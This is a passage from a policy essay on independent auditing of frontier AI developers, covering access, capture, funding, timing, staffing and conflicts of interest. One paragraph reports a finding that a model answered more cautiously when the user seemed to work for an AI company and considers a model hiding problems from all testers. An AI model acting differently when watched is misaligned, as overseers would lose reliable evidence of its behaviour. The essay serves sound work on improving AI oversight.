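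Government reviewers need outside checks too. Under a 2026 executive order, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for advanced hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider could catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds them, so they would be less independent of the officials whose standard they were checking than of the companies.

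### Objections and replies

The strongest doubts about access concern what an evaluator can do with it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would meet this objection by guaranteeing private conversations with relevant staff. Evaluators can also use these conversations to learn about dissent that the official documents leave out.

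Chiodo warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it harder to criticise them, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Neither offers data from AI companies, but the concern fits the evidence that panel members' views converge when they discuss a case. A company and its evaluators could reduce the risk by rotating staff and having some members of each team work off site. Those members would read the same evidence and write down their conclusions before hearing from their colleagues on site.

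Evaluators can face financial pressure even when the developer doesn't pay them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but it hopes to return in 2027 with deeper access, and OpenAI will help decide whether it does. An evaluator might unknowingly soften a report to protect that relationship. Unpaid work also favours organisations that can raise money elsewhere. The letter proposes funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering. An independent fund could provide this if developers had to pay into it and had no say in which evaluators it supported.

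Thorough reviews may also take longer than developers are willing to wait. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At that pace, a four-month assessment like Apollo's could span several releases. But evaluators already inside the company can start earlier and assess the tests and monitoring that successive models share. A company could also agree not to release a model until reviewers have finished a shorter check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argues that developers should complete structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run.

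There may not be enough qualified people to do all this. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. Using several teams to check one another would multiply the number of experts needed. Evaluators could save effort by getting a second opinion only on a random sample of judgments and on those on which a release depends, but they would still need at least two people who understand each subject.

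Better access and more staff won't help much if the model behaves differently when it is under review. Krywko reports that Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the model seemed to be talking to. Its answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average. A model that hid a problem from every tester would mislead all the reviewers at once. Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of ordinary use don't help to anticipate new problems.

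Even accurate outside judgments may change nothing if a company can ignore them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change companies' behaviour on their own. Bogen also wants common measurement standards, a duty to fix faults and clear responsibility for doing so. OpenAI's arrangement gives evaluators a way to influence releases, because the committee that receives Transluce's full report can halt a release. The published terms don't require the committee to respond. Requiring it to explain in writing why it rejected a serious warning would make the report harder to ignore.

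Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because so few people have the relevant expertise. Steinhardt signed the letter on embedded evaluators and leads an organisation that does this work. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI; another writer works at Transluce. These ties don't show that the arguments in either document are wrong, and the letter would impose strict conditions on its own signatories. OpenAI's pilot protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally delay a move from reviewing a company to working for it.

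Disclosing a conflict of interest informs readers but leaves the conflicted person on the panel. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. It can use this power to screen for legitimate concerns about security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could also use it to keep out a harsh critic. It would be safer for the company to clear a larger pool of reviewers in advance and for someone else to draw the team from it at random.
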